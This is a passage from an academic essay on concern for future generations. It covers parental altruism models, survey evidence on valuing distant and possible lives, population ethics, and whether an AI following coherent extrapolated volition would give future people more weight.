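Barro's model makes the more precise prediction that a parent's gift to a child will fall by exactly a dollar if the parent starts with a dollar less and the child with a dollar more. Altonji, Hayashi and Kotlikoff (1997) tested this on American families in *Parental Altruism and Inter Vivos Transfers*. McGarry (2000) gives an example in *Testing Parental Altruism*. A mother has $200 and her son has $50. She gives him $50, which leaves her with $150 and him with $100. If she had started with $199 and he with $51, she could have reached the same preferred division by giving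 him $49.

In the real families, moving a dollar from the child to the parents raised the parents' gift by less than 13 cents, not the full dollar that the altruism model predicts. Altonji and colleagues concluded that the data strongly reject the model. The test shows that parents don't treat the family's money as one pot, but it doesn't measure how much they care about their children. Under the model, a mother with a *b* of 0.2 should adjust her gift by a full dollar just as one with a *b* of 0.9 should, as long as both give something.

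McGarry argues that even a perfectly altruistic parent could fail the test. If a son earns less this year, his mother may expect him to earn less in later years too and save some money to help him then, so this year's gift rises by less than the dollar the test requires. McGarry found that parents' gifts depend on a child's past income as well as current income, which fits this explanation. In each of the two years studied, about 13 percent of the children in the survey received money, but only 5.5 percent received it in both years, so gifts in a single year are a poor guide to lifetime support.

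Even a perfect measure of gifts would mostly cover gifts to children the parents know. It would be little help in predicting how the same people would vote on a mine that will leak in 250 years.

### Asking people about distant lives

Maureen Cropper and colleagues (1994) surveyed members of the public, asking them to choose between programs that would save lives now and ones that would save lives in the future. Shane Frederick (2003) found that answers to such questions depend heavily on how the researcher asks them. Nesje cites both among the evidence that people's concern for future generations extends beyond their own families.

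The wording of the question could affect the result. Suppose a woman would rather save 100 people today than 200 people a century from now. She may care less about the later people, but she may also expect doctors to have found another way to save them by then, or doubt that the program meant to save them will still be running. Asked instead whether a death in a century is as bad as a death this year, she may say yes. Her first answer suggests a discount factor well below 1 and her second a factor of exactly 1, though her concern hasn't changed.

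The choice also combines distance in time with distance between people. Hagenbach and Saucet (2025) argue in *Intertemporal Universalism* that work on ordinary impatience has neglected the social side of decisions that balance people living today against people in the future, and they have designed a laboratory experiment on altruism to study it. Someone may give little weight to people in 2300 because they live later, or because they are strangers. To tell which, a researcher would need to compare this weight with the weight the person gives to strangers alive now.

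How far concern reaches depends greatly on the answer. If Alice cares less about people with every generation that separates them from her, her concern eventually falls to almost nothing. But if she gives every stranger a weight of 0.02, whenever they live, her concern falls from Amy to the first descendants she will never know and then stays constant. At that weight, she would give up 10 units to prevent a loss of 1,000 but not a loss of 100, whether the mine leaked in 250 years or in 100,000.

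## What concern for descendants says about people who may never exist

Alice's discount factor determines how much weight she gives the people living ten generations from now, but not whether there should be a thousand of them or a million. Decisions like the one in Ignace affect how many people are born and who they are, so living people need some attitude toward people who may never exist.

### Whichever grandchild Alice has

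Suppose Amy is still single when the valley's residents decide whether to replace their lead pipes. If they do, she will marry a member of the work crew and have a daughter, Rose. If they don't, she will marry a schoolteacher and have a different daughter, Iris. Rose's welfare would be 90, and Iris's would be 70 because she would grow up drinking water contaminated with lead.

If the valley keeps the lead pipes, Iris has no obvious complaint, because with new pipes she would never have lived, and a life at 70 is well worth living. Philosophers call this difficulty the *nonidentity problem*, and Schwartz raised it about policies on fuel and transport. Even a minor decision can raise it, and *Justice Unconceived* uses the example of whether to give a small town its own school.

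Nobody loves a particular child who has not been conceived, but Alice already wants her grandchild to grow up healthy, whoever that turns out to be. This wish gives her a reason to replace the pipes. Philosophers call a wish about whoever fits a description *de dicto* and a wish about a particular person *de re*. If Alice had only a *de re* wish about Iris, she would have no reason to want new pipes, because they would not give Iris a better life.

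This is an advantage of indirect inclusion. An advocate whose only job was to stop particular future people from being made worse off could not object to the lead pipes, but a grandmother could. Mazor's manna argument has the same advantage, because living adults have a complaint against overuse whichever children they go on to have.

The advantage disappears if the advocate speaks for whoever will live in the valley in 2200. Heyd (1992) argues in *Genethics* that if people are going to exist whatever we decide, they have claims on us even though our choices affect which people they are, because any human being will need clean air, food and water.

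Alice's wish will also change once a child arrives. If the valley keeps the pipes and Amy has Iris, Alice will love Iris and would be appalled at the thought of exchanging her for a healthier girl. She may even be glad that the valley kept the pipes. So a grandmother's later feelings are a poor test of whether the decision was right.

### How many guests to invite

Alice can want her descendants to fare well, whoever they are, without wanting any particular number of them, just as a host can want every guest to eat well without having a view on how many people to invite. The following three choices are about the valley ten generations from now, on a scale where 80 is a very good life and 0 is neither good nor bad.

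| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,000 people at 80 | 10,000 people at 80 |
| Size against welfare | 1,000 people at 80 | 10,000 people at 40 |
| Ending | 1,000 people at 80 | Nobody, because everyone alive agrees to have no children |

In the choice about size, Alice's descendants fare equally well either way, so her wish that they do well gives her no reason to prefer either option. When people in the larger population would be worse off, she will prefer the smaller one if she looks at how well each descendant does. If she adds up their welfare, she will prefer the larger one, because its total is 400,000 rather than 80,000. Her wish doesn't settle whether she should add up their welfare. And if everyone agrees to have no children, she has no descendants who fare badly, so her wish gives her no reason to object.

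Alice may also want grandchildren, and she may be heartbroken if she has none. But that is a separate desire, and people can love their children deeply without wanting more of them.

If people cared about each descendant in proportion to their share of that person's descent, their concern would favor large families. When everyone has two children, Alice has eight great-grandchildren with an average share of one eighth in each, so her shares add up to 1. When everyone has four, she has 64 great-grandchildren with the same average share, and the total is 8. Few people would care eight times as much about the larger group, which suggests that family affection doesn't follow these shares.

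### A formula with a wish for children in it

In 1988, the economists Gary Becker and Robert Barro extended Barro's model of the family to parents who choose how many children to have. If a parent has *n* children, each with total welfare U, the children add

αn¹⁻ᵋU

to the parent's own total. Here α is the weight the parent gives an only child, and ε measures how quickly concern for each child falls as the family grows. With α at 0.5, the children add the following amounts.

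| Family | ε = 0 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One child at 80 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Four children at 80 | 160 | 80 | 40 |
| Four children at 40 | 80 | 40 | 20 |

When ε is 1, only the children's average welfare matters, so four happy children add no more than one equally happy child. This matches Alice's wish that whatever descendants she has should fare well. When ε is 0, every child counts in full. Becker and Barro assumed a value in between, so the parents in their model want more children at the same level of welfare and weigh this wish against the cost of raising them. The wish for more children is an assumption of the model and doesn't follow from caring about children's welfare.

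When ε is 0.5, a valley population ten times as large counts about 3.2 times as much if its members are equally well off, and 1.6 times as much if they are half as well off, so the formula ranks the larger population higher in both cases. When ε is above about 0.7, it ranks the smaller population higher if the larger one would halve everyone's welfare.

The result also depends on which lives are assigned zero welfare. In Barro's original model, adding 100 to everyone's welfare changes no decisions, because the number of people is fixed. When parents choose how many children to have, it can change the number they want. With ε at 0.5, they prefer one child with a welfare of 80 to four with 30 each. Adding 100 to each child's welfare reverses this, so they prefer four at 130 to one at 180. An economist can't find the right zero by observing what parents give to children they already have, because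 those gifts would be the same wherever zero was set.

### Enough people to keep the festival going

Scheffler's argument that many of our projects need successors gives people a clearer reason to want the valley to have a future. It gives much less guidance about how many people should live there. A thousand people can keep a yearly festival going about as well as ten thousand, though they may be too few for a university. Once there are enough people to sustain the things Alice values, more people add little to them.

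Even the reason to avoid an ending weakens if everyone sincerely agrees to it. People who gave up having children after careful thought would presumably have accepted that their festivals and research would end too. Infants already alive could not have agreed, and they would suffer most, since they would grow old with nobody younger to produce their food or nurse them. Concern for the living is therefore a strong reason against the plan in practice, but that reason would disappear if the adults could somehow provide for the infants' old age.

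An AI following coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would favor a larger population only if living people's extrapolated wishes did. If those wishes conflicted, the AI would have no agreement to act on, but doing nothing would still affect how many people came to exist.

### Leaving the decision to the creators

Heyd does not think it is a defect that concern for descendants leaves these choices open. He argues that things can be good or bad only *for* someone. There can therefore be value only if there are people who value things, and their existence has no value apart from what they give it. He compares human beings to the standard meter rod in Paris, which people could use to measure other things but not the rod itself.

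He calls people *potential* if their existence depends on the choice at hand, and gives them no moral standing in that choice. Everyone else is *actual*, including people who will be born whatever the chooser does. The same child can be potential for one chooser and actual for another. If two couples on a desert island have no power or right to interfere in each other's family plans, each couple's future child is potential for its parents but actual for the neighbors, who must take its interests into account.

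Heyd argues that decisions about whom to create should depend only on the interests, ideals, rights and duties of actual people, a view he calls *generocentrism*. He thinks Rawls's family feeling can explain why parents save for children they are going to have, but can't determine whether anyone should become the head of a family. He also denies that there is a best size for a population, because living people may value numbers and living standards differently. He thinks it could not be morally wrong for all of humanity to decide to stop having children.

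Jan Narveson, whose 1967 article helped start the modern debate, held a related view. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) quotes his slogan that we favor making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people." Narveson was not neutral about making miserable people, because a miserable child would exist and suffer, whereas a couple who decide against having a happy child neglect nobody's happiness.

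Heyd thinks this difference is inconsistent with Narveson's starting point. If being born does not benefit a happy child, because she would otherwise not have existed, then for the same reason it does not harm a miserable one.

Alice's wish for her descendants also leads to Narveson's conclusion, but for a different reason. A miserable grandchild would frustrate her wish, but the absence of a happy one would not. Living people's concern can therefore discourage creating miserable lives even if nobody has a claim not to be born.

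But this works only if the creators have such a wish. The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who don't want children but accept $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over to a slaveholder. Heyd replies that a child, once born, has a right not to be sold, and that the bargain reflects badly on the parents. He thinks people would be somewhat less outraged if the parents knew they could not prevent the sale, and even then he denies that conceiving the child wrongs it. That is hard to accept, since the couple would be creating the child to profit from its slavery.

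### Thirty-six million lives

Critics of Heyd's view can object that it leaves too much to present taste. Suppose the valley's agreement fixes the population for 100,000 years, or 4,000 generations. If each generation has 1,000 people, 4 million people will live, and if each has 10,000, 40 million will. That difference of 36 million lives is far larger than any effect of the lead pipes, and it could depend on whether people alive now enjoy a quiet valley. Hubinger's worry about tyrannies of the present extended to people who might have lived but never will.

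Heyd could say that "taste" is the wrong word for motives this deep. People have children to outlast their own deaths and to finish what they started, and he expects these motives to keep humanity going. They are less useful for deciding how many people there should be, because a few children can satisfy them. He would add that the 36 million have lost nothing, because nobody exists who missed out on living.

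But Heyd's opponents can hold that a world with more happy lives is better even if it is better for nobody in particular, so they don't need to identify a victim. Heyd admits that he can't directly refute this view. He rejects it because he thinks its consequences are harder to accept than those of his own.

His view also has the awkward consequence for CEV that the more completely living people controlled the future, the fewer decisions would have to take account of future people's claims. He writes that once everyone fully controls reproduction, all future people become potential. An AI that decided for thousands of years who would exist would therefore owe those people nothing when it chose whether to create them. They would have claims only once their existence was settled and the AI had to decide how to treat them.

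### What living people say about creating lives

If present wishes decide how many people will live, it matters what those wishes are. Caviola and colleagues asked Americans whether adding one person would make a hypothetical world better or worse, on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning equally good. Everyone already in that world was neither happy nor unhappy.

| Person added | Empty world | World of 1 million | World of 10 billion |
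|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy | 5.64 | 5.06 | 4.74 |
| Extremely unhappy | 2.38 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

The figures for 1 million people come from a study with 157 participants, and the others come from a study with 369. On average, people thought that adding a happy person was about as good as adding an unhappy person was bad, which conflicts with both Narveson's view and Heyd's. An earlier survey by the economist Dean Spears had similar results. Nearly 75 percent of his respondents thought that a couple deciding whether to have another child should consider both the prospect of a life full of happiness and that of a life full of suffering. Only 15 percent thought that suffering alone was relevant.

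But respondents did not want as many happy people as possible. In another study, Caviola and colleagues asked 402 people to choose between two happy civilizations that would last for millions of years, one ten times as large as the other. People in both were equally happy, and neither civilization would run short of resources or become overpopulated. This is close to the valley's choice about size. On a similar scale, where 7 is a strong preference for the larger civilization, the average was 5.12 when the choice was between 1,000 and 10,000 people, but 3.71 when it was between 1 billion and 10 billion. The median ideal size was 1.5 million people.

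Taken at face value, these answers imply a preference for a future population far smaller than today's. But the question left open whether other people would exist elsewhere, so respondents may not have thought they were choosing the size of all humanity. Several respondents also mentioned overcrowding, even though the instructions ruled it out.

When people must trade population size against welfare, they seem to care about both total and average welfare. Their concern for the average led them to judge it better to add suffering people to a miserable world if the newcomers were less miserable than everyone else. In the other studies, however, they thought that adding an unhappy person made a world worse.

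People's views on whether a world should exist vary even more with how the question is asked. Respondents wanted about 75 percent of the population to be happy before they would prefer the world to exist when happiness resembled falling in love and unhappiness resembled torture, and about 62 percent when both were mild and equally intense. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites a survey that asked when people would push a button to create a new world. On average, they wanted about 100 happy people for every unhappy one, or 99 percent. The Center campaigns against suffering, but the difference is still large, and it may show that people demand more of a world when they have to create it themselves.

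In a review for the Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, Stijn Bruers has only weak confidence in the finding that people value adding happy and unhappy people symmetrically. Bruers expects people's answers to depend on which other populations they could choose. The differences between the surveys support that doubt. They also make the objection about present taste more serious, because whoever worded the question could influence how many people ever live.

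### Seats for people who may never live

A theorist who distrusts the preferences of people alive now could make possible people parties to the agreement in their own right. Arrhenius and Andersson point out that if principles are just because "we all" would agree to them, the choice of who counts as "we" affects which principles are just. Choosing whether to include possible people can reverse the result.

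In the earlier choice between 1,000 people at 80 and 10,000 at 40, a party who knows that she will live prefers the smaller population, where she gets 80. If the parties are instead 10,000 possible people, each with an equal chance of being among those who live, they prefer the larger population. It guarantees each of them 40, while the smaller one gives each a one-in-ten chance of 80, which is worth 8 on average. Fairness among the parties doesn't settle which of these two groups should choose.

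Rawls's parties know that they exist. Heyd notes that Rawls expected them to prefer a high average to a high total, and overlooked that a smaller society might not include all of them. But Heyd would object to the calculation for possible people, because it treats never existing as a welfare of 0, and on his view there is nobody to have that welfare. If the possible people followed Rawls in judging policies by the worst case, they would struggle to choose between them. Almost any policy would leave some of them out, so the worst case would usually be never existing, unless a policy risked creating lives worse than nothing.

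A real list of possible people would be far longer than 10,000. Rose and Iris would both need seats in the assembly, although no outcome includes both of them. Brandstedt doubts that such an assembly could accept any principle, because every decision would prevent some of its members from existing. Heyd observes that a member who volunteered to give up her place would also give up the places of all her possible descendants. In this assembly, Hubin's paradox about which generations can take part applies to every individual.

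Bargaining theories don't help include people who may never exist either. Arrhenius (1999) explains in *Mutual Advantage Contractarianism and Future Generations* that it is already hard to include later generations in contracts based on mutual advantage, and people who never live have even less to bargain with.

Ackerman's theory avoids the crowded assembly, because only people who exist can challenge what others own. But this lets the living reduce the number of challenges by having fewer children. In Arrhenius and Andersson's manna example, 100,000 grains were too few for two generations of 75,000. If each generation had only 50,000 members and could still produce 25,000 new grains, the later one would have 75,000 grains, more than enough. If the living had no children, nobody would be left to challenge them. Arrhenius and Andersson set aside changes in population size, calling them a "great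 challenge" for Ackerman.

A more limited arrangement would give seats only to the people who will actually live, after someone else has decided how many there will be. Their representative could insist on safe pipes without knowing whether she was speaking for Rose or Iris. But she could not help choose between 1,000 people and 10,000, because she would not yet know how many people she represented. The living would still make that choice, unless they accepted a theory, independent of anyone's agreement, of what makes one population better than another.

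## Whether reflection would widen living people's concern

A supporter of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) can admit that living people's concern for the future is narrow. The AI would act on what everyone would want if they knew more and had thought longer, rather than on their current wishes, and the supporter expects that people would then care about the future much more widely. Reflection could build on concern that people already have. *Responsibility to future generations* brings together surveys in 34 countries, which found that people care about later generations even when this requires some sacrifice from their own.

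### Mistakes and attachments

Ignorance is the easiest defect for reflection to remove. If Alice doesn't know that the old mine will leak, she will leave it open however much she loves her descendants. An AI with information about the leak would extrapolate what Alice would want if she had that information too.

Reflection might also make up for a weak imagination. Alice can picture Amy's face, but not the faces of people living ten generations from now. *Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences* reports that the way survey participants divided resources was consistent with people discounting later generations because they feel socially distant. It suggests that those generations might feel closer to people who knew how many descendants they were likely to have over the next 250 years. An extrapolated Alice could even come to know a family of that time as well as she knows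 her neighbors.

The effect of reflection on inconsistent wishes is harder to predict. Suppose Ben says that a death in a century is as bad as a death today, but he would rather save 100 people now than 200 then, even if both rescues were certain to work. He could choose to save the 200, or he could decide that he never really thought the deaths equally bad. Either would make him consistent. Yudkowsky calls this kind of self-contradiction *muddle* and wanted muddled wishes to count for less, so until Ben makes up his mind, his concern for later people may lose influence.

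In Yudkowsky's example, CEV leaves out Fred's wish to kill Steve because Fred himself disapproves of hatred. But few grandmothers disapprove of loving their grandchildren more than strangers, and CEV is supposed to include the parts of people's character that they would want included. Alice might keep her devotion to Amy and still be ashamed of taking Dora's water, since most people already think it wrong to take a neighbor's water. Fewer people think it wrong to refuse a large sacrifice for strangers 250 years away, so they are less likely to be ashamed of refusing.

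Reflection may also leave people indifferent to whether happy people come into existence. Heyd and Narveson both thought about the question at length and knew the arguments, but still denied, perhaps wrongly, that the happiness a person would have is a reason to create them.

### When extrapolated wishes disagree

CEV acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want to stop an AI from turning them into paperclips, but people would still disagree about pizza toppings, so an AI following CEV should prevent the first and not interfere with the second. If people's extrapolated wishes about the year 3000 varied as much as their tastes in pizza, it would not act on those wishes either.

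How bad this would be for future people depends on what happens without the AI. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to leave options open wherever it couldn't predict what humanity would decide. That would help people born in 2300 if it kept an old forest standing until someone had decided what to do with it. It wouldn't help with the mine, because only Alice's generation can seal it, and that chance would pass if the AI waited for agreement.

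Agreement in this sense depends on how strong and clear people's wishes are, as well as how many people share them. Yudkowsky thought that a strong, clear wish of 10 percent of humanity might counter a slight, muddled wish of 60 percent. He gave no formula, but one could measure a wish's force by multiplying the number of people who have it by its strength, then halving the result if the wish is muddled. In the valley, sixty people want to spend nothing on the mine, and ten want to seal it, with a wish of strength 5.

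| The sixty people's wish | Its force | Force of the ten people's wish |
|---|---|---|
| None, because they don't mind either way | 0 | 50 |
| Slight (strength 1) and muddled | 30 | 50 |
| Moderate (strength 2) and clear | 120 | 50 |

A devoted minority can therefore protect future people against indifference, but not against a majority that clearly wants the same resources for itself.

Yudkowsky also wanted it to be easier for extrapolated wishes to prevent something than to bring it about, especially if the wishes would emerge only after much extrapolation. If our very distant extrapolated selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, he thought this was a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they have. Concern for people thousands of years away might also emerge only after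 long reflection. It could then be strong enough to stop the living from burying waste in a leaky canister, but too weak to make them pay to dig up one already buried.

These rules might not survive, however. In a note in the essay, Yudkowsky worried that requiring compromise from the start would make the system too hard to improve later. He was prepared to let a sufficiently strong majority rewrite it entirely, and that majority could abolish any protection the minority had won.

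### The selfish majority

Reflection might also show that most people are selfish at heart. Yudkowsky considered the possibility that only 20 percent of humanity would turn out to care about being good. He replied that anyone who calls humanity rotten must be comparing it with something better, and that this standard also comes from a human mind, where the AI can find it. He guessed that most people want to be better than they are, but called his reasoning for this "worthless."

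Arbital makes the case harder. Ninety percent of people, once extrapolated, want rights for themselves and the freedom to create artificial people and hurt them. They would enjoy ruling over their creations so much that the other 10 percent couldn't stop them even by using all their bargaining strength. Arbital suggests a procedure with a fallback:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone's wishes.
2. It then extrapolates the wishes of the people who contributed to the project, who may only approve or reject the first result.
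3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but discards any part of a person's decision-making that would disregard other people if it had unchecked power.
4. The contributors vote on the new result, and if they reject that as well, the AI shuts down.

The fallback is meant to be poetic justice, because someone who would disregard everyone else if he had the power can't consistently complain when they disregard him.

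A first result that disregards future people might not trigger the fallback. The contributors are supposed to reject the first result only if it is too horrible to allow, even if they expect the fallback to produce something better. Contributors who care as little about future people as everyone else does might not be horrified by a world in which everyone now alive flourishes but people ten generations later drink contaminated water.

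If they did reject it, a lot would depend on who counts as "other people." The victims in Arbital's example don't exist when the vote takes place, and the selfish majority might treat one another well. The fallback therefore has to count people who don't exist yet to be sure of removing such a majority's cruel wishes. It would then also discard the wishes of a man who wanted descendants only to torment them. But it probably wouldn't discard Alice's, since her concern for generation 10 is very small but not zero. A stricter filter could discard the wishes of anyone who wouldn't extrapolate future people, but that would include the supporters of ordinary CEV, who propose to extrapolate only the living.

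The appeal to poetic justice is also weaker here. Suppose Carla treats everyone alive fairly but gives no thought to the year 3000. If the contributors discard her wishes, she can point out that she would never have disregarded theirs. They would have to answer that she was being unfair to future people. But if future people can complain of unfairness, they may be entitled to more than indirect consideration through other people's wishes.

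### "It wasn't right"

Arbital defends leaving mammals out of CEV partly on the grounds that if people wouldn't decide to include them even after full reflection, "it wasn't right" to include them. The same argument would apply to future people, so CEV could never wrong them by leaving them out.

The argument depends on a theory of what "right" means, which Alignment Forum's *normative extrapolated volition* sets out. On this theory, when someone asks what is right, the answer is whatever would result from extrapolating that person's mind as it is at that moment. People can be wrong about the result, just as they can miscount apples, and they can't change what is right by changing themselves. If a pill made you want to kill people, killing would still be wrong.

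Even if this theory is true, Arbital's conclusion doesn't follow, because the theory defines what is right separately for each person, whereas CEV combines the wishes of billions. Suppose Alice's extrapolated self would include future people but most other people's would not. Under the theory, Alice is correct when she says that it was right to include them. Arbital accepts this in the case of the selfish majority, whose decision would not be right from the minority's point of view. Yudkowsky had also written that a CEV has "no moral authority" and that he would not be obliged to change his mind if it conflicted with his own view.

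The theory applies to future people too. Suppose a woman born in 2100 says it was wrong to leave her out of the extrapolation. If her extrapolated self would agree, her statement is true in her sense of "wrong." The people who left her out may be right in their sense, but the theory gives no reason to prefer their sense to hers.

Critics can also reject the theory itself. One objection is that a person can know what her extrapolated self would want and still sensibly ask whether it would be good. Alignment Forum replies that two things can be identical even when it takes a lot of thought to see that they are. That is a fair reply, but it shows only that the theory could be true. Someone who agrees with Barry that leaving future people a poorer planet is unjust, whatever anyone feels about them, can still say that all of extrapolated humanity might be mistaken.

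*Position* (2026) similarly objects that CEV is "volitional all the way down." It proposes that an AI should meet minimum standards of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness that even humanity's extrapolated wishes can't override. For example, the standards would forbid a kindly deception even if CEV called for it. A minimum standard of living for future people could work the same way, but it would need a different justification. *Position* defends its standards by arguing that they help people achieve almost any goal, but most people can achieve their goals without caring about people in the year 3000.

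*Societal and technological progress* (2025) questions the assumption that an idealized state reflects people's values more correctly than the messy preferences they express now. Anyone who uses CEV to defend indirect inclusion needs that assumption to justify setting aside the narrow concern people have today.

### Ancient Greeks and Europeans of 1300

If extrapolation reached the same result from any starting generation, it would have removed whatever was narrow about each one. Arbital's story about the ancient Greeks and their glorious deaths in battle illustrates the hope that it would.

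In an early online discussion of CEV, one participant thought modern Westerners would probably hate a world based on the extrapolated wishes of Europeans alive in 1300. By the same reasoning, our descendants would hate a world based on our extrapolated wishes. Another replied that a good extrapolation would prevent this, whichever generation it started from. The first participant answered that extrapolating an AI that wanted only paperclips would surely not lead to human values, so the starting point must matter at least sometimes.

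Europeans in 1300 were much more like us than such an AI would be, but it is unclear how far a shared human psychology would take them toward our values. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who wants to hunt well and become chief, with a computer scientist, who wants to know whether a large random pattern in a mathematical game would eventually die out. The hunter-gatherer might come to share this interest after enough education. But if a different education would have given him a different interest, the result depends as much on the teaching as on him.

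One suggestion was that extrapolated people would influence one another as they developed, as real people did between ancient Greece and today. But history might have gone differently, so even if an AI could lead the ancient Greeks to modern values by retracing it, this wouldn't show that reflection leads to those values.

In the reply about Europeans in 1300, the test of an extrapolation is also whether later people would accept its results. It is hard to see why their opinion should be the test if they have no claim to take part in it.

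### Whether reflective people would converge

Yudkowsky had two reasons to expect agreement. Many disagreements rest on factual mistakes or poor reasoning, which extrapolation would correct. He also thought that hatreds tend to cancel out because groups that hate each other have conflicting wishes, while goodwill adds up because people who love everyone have wishes that agree.

This could help Dora even if nobody became impartial. Alice wants the water for Amy, and Dan, once he has forgiven Dora, wants it for her. Those wishes conflict, but both parents might also want every child in the valley to have enough to drink, and the AI could act on that. Preferences for one's own generation don't cancel out in the same way, because everyone whose wishes the AI extrapolates is alive now. If they all want more for the living at the expense of people in 2300, those wishes add up, just as goodwill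 does.

A commenter in an online discussion titled *CEV* expected more extrapolation to produce less agreement, because people's ideas of who they would like to become vary widely. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, makes a similar argument by analogy. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after 10 meters but far apart after 100 miles. People have done very little moral reflection so far, so their present agreement may be like the walkers' closeness after 10 meters. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) goes further and denies that people build their ethics on a shared human core.

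Forethought points out that much past moral progress came about because mistreated groups protested, went on strike and organized, which makes that progress weaker evidence that reflection brings people together. Future people can't protest or organize, and people who never exist can't complain that nobody created them. In CEV, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to model how people would change one another's minds, but the model would include only people alive now. Nobody born in 2100 could answer them the way Anna Wheeler helped answer James Mill.

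Forethought also doubts that people would follow their reflective selves. A man buying his wife a birthday present may suspect that years of ethical reflection would convince him her interests matter no more than anyone else's, but he will probably buy the present anyway. An AI following CEV wouldn't have to persuade him, because it would act directly on his extrapolated wishes. But under Yudkowsky's rules, this change in his values shouldn't count if he wouldn't want it to, so his extrapolated wishes would still favor his wife.

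The case against convergence is strongest if there are no moral facts independent of what people want. People who start with different views and reason in different ways would then have no independent truth to correct them. To converge, even two people who both wanted to create as much happiness as possible would have to agree on which experiences are best and what kinds of minds should have them. If there are independent moral facts, people are more likely to agree about them, but Forethought thinks the truth might seem so strange that they wouldn't want to act on it.

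However, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people would agree closely enough to achieve most of the value the future could hold, which they think is a narrow target. Protecting people from poisoned water requires much less agreement. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that people with very different values agree that health matters, because it is useful for almost any purpose. The lack of convergence is therefore a more serious problem for decisions about how many people there should be and what kinds of lives they should have.

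Future people might also do fairly well even if people's views did not converge. People who became millions of times richer could satisfy most of their ordinary wants and still have plenty to give away. But some wants have no limit, such as a wish to own galaxies, and Forethought estimates that billionaires give away only about 6 percent of what their wealth could earn. Forethought considers trade more promising. If most people mainly want a good life in our own galaxy, a minority with larger ambitions could have the rest, and both groups would get nearly everything they want. A minority that cared about the distant future could make a similar bargain, unless others threatened to harm future people to extract concessions.

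### Ten minutes of discussion

*The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax* describes an experimental game that Kamijo and colleagues designed, in which groups of three stood for successive generations. Each group had ten minutes to discuss whether to take a selfish option or a sustainable one. Only 28 percent of groups chose the sustainable option when no one represented later generations, compared with 60 percent when one member did.

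So discussion did not lead most unrepresented groups to protect their successors. But the 28 percent doesn't show whether talking made people more or less generous, because that would require a comparison with groups that chose in silence. Discussion might make a group more generous if one member reminds the others of the people who come next, or less generous if all three reassure one another that everyone would take the money.

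Reminding people of their own stake in the future may not help either. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density*, researchers gave some players in a shared-resource game a 50 percent chance of inheriting the pool in the next generation, matching the genetic relatedness of parent and child. They concluded that stressing a person's future stake may backfire when a resource depends on many people's cooperation. They also cautioned that the game probably didn't capture how parents feel about their children, and that all the players were students in Singapore.

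None of this comes close to the reflection that CEV requires. Kamijo's players had ten minutes, whereas an extrapolated person would know what the AI knew, would have considered far more arguments, and might have become more like the person she wished to be. Even if 90 percent of the groups had chosen the sustainable option, that would have been equally weak evidence about such a person. A longer experiment could show whether people's concern for later generations keeps growing over months of study and argument or soon levels off, but even its most thoughtful participants would have done only a small part of the reflection that CEV requires.
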